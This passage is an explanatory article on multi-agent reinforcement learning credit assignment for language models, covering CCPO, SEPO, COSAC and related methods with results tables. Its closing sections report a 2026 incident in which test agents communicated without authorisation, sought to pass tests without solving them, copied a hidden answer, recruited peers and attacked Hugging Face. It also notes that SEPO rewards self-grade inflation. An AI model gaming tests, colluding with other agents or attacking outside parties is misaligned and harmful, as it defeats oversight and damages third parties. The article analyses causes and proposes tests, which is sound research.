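|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the basic difference reward, CCPO lets the remaining teammate react, because the Solver writes a new answer when the reasoning is missing.

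The benefit for the Thinker is less certain than the table suggests. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo mark doesn't change the Thinker's average update, since the solo answer doesn't depend on anything the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can reduce noise, but their proof compares it with subtracting nothing, while GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Suppose the Thinker's reasoning is useless on some problem and the Solver gets it right half the time with or without it. Subtracting an independent solo mark from the shared mark then raises the variance of the Thinker's signal from 0.25 to 0.5, although the rescaling in step 6 may also affect what the Thinker learns.

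Li and colleagues trained four pairs with GRPO on 7,500 problems, with the same model in both roles. MATH500 has 500 problems of the same kind as those in the training set, and AMC23 has 40 competition problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
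| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are 5 to 11 problems out of 500, each from a single training run. The AMC23 results are gains of four to six problems and a loss of five, though they look more dramatic. With a different learning algorithm and the model Olmo 3 7B, CCPO scored 84.4 on MATH500, compared with 87.0 for the shared reward. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward. These results suggest to me that the method can work, but not that it reliably improves performance.

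Another test showed that the Solver sometimes did almost as well without the Thinker. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, the smallest pair's score on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points, but the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B pairs' scores fell by only 1.4 and 1.6 points.

The same paper proposes SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which the agents grade themselves and each other. The team receives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the grades change each agent's reward by at most 0.2. An agent that grades itself highly gains a little more when the answer is right and loses a little more when it is wrong. Exaggerating its own grade therefore raises its expected reward if the team is right more than half the time. Results with SEPO were mixed too.

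### The cost of imagining different text

A counterfactual over text takes more computation than one over recorded rover positions, because each agent has read the earlier messages. Without the planner's message, the other agents might have written a different draft and review, so the models have to generate both again. Removing each of the first three agents in turn from a chain of four requires six new messages. Doing the same for the first nine agents in a chain of ten requires 45, and the program also has to score nine more final answers.

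CCPO keeps this cost low by having only two agents, so one extra answer and one extra mark are enough. COSAC, which Deshmukh and colleagues released in April 2026, is for longer chains. It defines an agent's credit as

Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

where R is the team's score and aₖ is what agent k wrote. The credit is the change in the team's expected score once agent k has written its part.

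Suppose a planner writes a good plan half the time. A coder then produces a working program 90 per cent of the time after a good plan and 30 per cent after a poor one. The team scores 1 for a working program, so it averages 0.6.

| Plan | Program | Score minus average | Planner's credit | Coder's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | works | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| good | fails | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
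| poor | works | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| poor | fails | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In the third row, the coder rescues a poor plan. A shared reward would give both agents +0.4, while COSAC's credit penalises the planner and rewards the coder. The two credits in each row add up to the shared reward.

This is a sequential version of the aristocrat utility, the averaging form of the difference reward. The original holds every teammate's action fixed, and the score depends only on the program, so the planner would get no credit in any row. COSAC holds only the earlier agents' actions fixed and lets the later agents respond.

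Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on a team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, each a separately trained copy of a small language model. One round of training works like this:

1. The team makes 12 attempts at a programming task, and automatic tests score each final program.
2. A fixed text-encoding model turns each agent's output into a list of numbers, and the training program groups similar outputs together.
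3. A regression predicts the score from the groups that the four outputs fall into, including pairs of groups.
4. For each agent, the models produce imagined continuations of the attempt. Some keep the agent's output and replace everything after it, while others replace the agent's output as well. The regression scores both kinds, and the difference between their averages is the agent's credit.
5. The program updates the agents from first to last. When it reaches the reviewer, only the planner and implementer have changed, so the imagined continuations still match the policies that produced the attempts.

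COSAC never runs the tests on its imagined continuations. C3, another recent method, reruns the real pipeline for each continuation. With 12 attempts per round, four agents and four replays per agent, C3 would need 192 test runs in addition to the original 12, while COSAC would need no extra runs.

The continuations still take computation. Comparing one continuation of each kind for all four agents requires 16 new outputs, if the models write each in full and the program reuses none. COSAC therefore saves the most when scoring takes a lot of time or computation, such as when a person or a slow simulator does it. Automatic tests of short programs probably take less computation than writing the programs.

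### How well COSAC worked

COSAC's advantage grew with team size in an artificial task with known rewards. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible reward during training, so lower is better. Both methods made the same number of reward calls.

| Agents | Shared reward | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

The shared reward was slightly better for two agents, the team size used in the CCPO experiments. This fits the earlier calculation that a single teammate adds little noise.

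The regression can also mislead the agents when the reward isn't a sum of their separate contributions, as in a game where two agents earn +1 if both choose even numbers or both choose odd ones, and −1 otherwise. When COSAC modeled the reward as such a sum, its shortfall was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the shared reward. Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced it to 0.084. The number of possible terms grows quickly if larger groups of agents interact, so a designer needs some idea of which agents depend on each other.

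On the programming tasks, COSAC reduced the shortfall by 61 per cent, from 0.133 to 0.052. However, one of the ten tasks accounts for 81 per cent of the gain, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the gain was mostly in learning speed.

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four on ten multiple-choice science questions. When the reward required the agents to agree on the correct answer, COSAC reached a final score of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the shared reward. When the reward counted individual correct answers, the shared reward scored slightly higher, 0.92 to 0.90, but the difference is within the margin of error.

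### Other methods from 2026

Hasan and colleagues avoid counterfactuals by checking each agent's work directly. Their team answers questions about disasters from satellite images and maps. A coordinating agent gives each specialist a written contract specifying what to produce and what evidence to use. At every step, automatic checks calculate the share of the contract's conditions that the agent met, which it receives as a local reward on top of the team's result. These rewards add up over the steps in which an agent is active, so an agent could earn more by prolonging the work. A penalty for long or repetitive runs counteracts this. Training with these rewards raised answer accuracy from 82 to 90 per cent, but the original team had learned only from corrected examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the contracts from that of reinforcement learning in general.

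Reusing stored results can make Shapley credit practical to compute. *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write five search queries at once for an advertising system. The program runs each query once and uses the stored results to score all 31 possible combinations. Policies trained with this credit reached a value of 66.7 in replayed auctions, compared with 43.3 for policies trained on the shared score and 60.3 before either kind of training. The results can be reused because no query depends on another. Agents that read each other's messages would have to write new ones for each combination.

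*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit as text. A language model reads the record of a whole episode and writes what each agent did to help or harm the result. Other language models use these comments to revise the agents' written instructions, so no network weights change. With 20 pistons pushing a ball, the method scored 22.9, against 14.3 for the best alternative. Its lead was smaller on written tasks. For example, it scored 60.2 per cent against 59.1 per cent on questions that combine several facts. The method depends on the first model being right about who caused what, as with the language-model judges in an earlier section.

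### Agents that gave up their own scores

All of these methods try to make each agent serve the team's score. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks served their group in a way nobody had asked for, by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many were looking for a way to pass their tests without solving the tasks.

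According to METR, the group's progress often depended on agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some of these agents crashed or ended their own runs while providing useful results. The tests scored each agent separately, so an agent that failed got no credit when others succeeded.

Many of the agents that helped may have had little to lose. OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages came from a set of 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. METR describes agents whose job was to recruit other agents that had little of their working budget left, and one agent was told in an appeal that its score was already lost. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing gives up only 0.02 of a pass on average. It is closer to the agent that drops a key it no longer needs than to rover 1, which loses a reward it could certainly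 have had. Yet METR also describes volunteers that would almost certainly fail their own task if their experiments failed. Having little to lose also doesn't explain why the agents helped.

### A shared reward as a possible cause

Earlier training with a shared reward may have taught the agents to sacrifice their own tasks for the team. Suppose five agents each have a task worth 1, and all of them receive the total. One agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving its task. If it gives up and gathers information instead, each of the other four becomes 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The expected total then changes by 4 × 0.05 − 0.10 = +0.10, so training on the total would favour the sacrifice. Training each agent on its own score would discourage it, because the expected score of the agent that gave up would fall by 0.10.

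A model trained this way could keep following the same policy in a test that scores agents separately, because training changes what a model tends to do and doesn't make it recalculate its reward in each new situation. OpenAI used a shared reward for its Dota 2 players, through the team spirit setting, but that is weak evidence of how it trained language models years later.

In its own explanation, OpenAI says that it trains its leading models to work together through a collaboration tool that lets a model assign parts of a task to other agents. When it reviewed its training records after the incident, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate without the tool, and training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where cooperation is useful. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised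 communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

This makes it plausible that multi-agent training affected the agents' behaviour. It doesn't establish that they had learned to give up their own scores, because OpenAI didn't say in its explanation how it divided rewards among agents that worked together. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. People outside OpenAI therefore don't know whether the agents ever trained on the kind of shared reward the hypothesis requires.

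### Following instructions from other agents

Another possible explanation is that the agents were following instructions they found in their surroundings. An agent that works under a coordinator usually does well by carrying out its assignment, even if it can't see how the assignment helps. After enough such training, it might treat a message from an unknown agent as an assignment too. It could follow that message without weighing the group's benefit against its own score, or without ever having had a score of its own to give up.

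Some of the evidence fits this explanation. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents that recruited others sometimes pressed them hard to take risks. OpenAI also lists as one cause of the incident messages that led other models away from their goal.

But METR also found that agents joined the attack partly because they expected the work to be useful to others and were generally inclined to help their peers. That fits training on a shared reward, though a language model could also have learned this inclination from human writing. The explanations can also overlap, because a developer who rewards assistants for the coordinator's success gives them a shared reward that they earn by following instructions.

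An experiment could separate the two tendencies by varying whether a sacrifice would help the group and whether another agent asks for it. The agent would need a good chance of passing its own task, so that it had something to lose. The table shows when each explanation predicts a sacrifice.

| | The sacrifice would help the group | The sacrifice would be useless |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent asks for it | both | instruction-following only |
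| Nobody asks | shared reward only | neither |

Another check would be to raise the agent's own chance of passing. An agent trained on a shared total should then become less willing to give up its task, while one that just follows instructions should change less. A more direct test would be to train copies of the same model on either separate or shared rewards, with everything else equal, and then compare them in tests with separate scores.

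Only OpenAI can settle what happened in this case, because its training records would show whether the agents had separate tasks and how it rewarded them. METR couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, and OpenAI has since shut it down and restricted access to its weights. Experiments on other models could show that a shared reward can produce such sacrifices, but not that it did so here.

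### When sacrifice helps the wrong goal

Rover 1 should make the longer trip because the team reward measures what the designer wants, which is more observed sites. The agents in the July incident, by contrast, gave up their scores for a group that was trying to cheat on the test. The designers wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, so the more an agent helped the group, the less useful the test was. An agent that cared only about its own score might have cheated too, but would have had no reason to risk that score for the others.

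Better credit assignment doesn't protect against this, because it measures each agent's contribution to whatever is rewarded. OpenAI found that one agent in training had copied a hidden reference answer and received a positive reward for it. If a teammate had passed on such an answer, CCPO would have given that teammate full credit whenever the Solver failed alone. A shared reward would also have reinforced the copying, but less precisely.

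An agent's willingness to make sacrifices for a group is useful only if the group's goal is the one the designer intended. Designers who train agents to make such sacrifices should also test them with groups that have other goals, including groups whose members ask politely for help and have good reasons to want it. OpenAI says it will expand its training and testing of how agents respond to messages from unverified sources.
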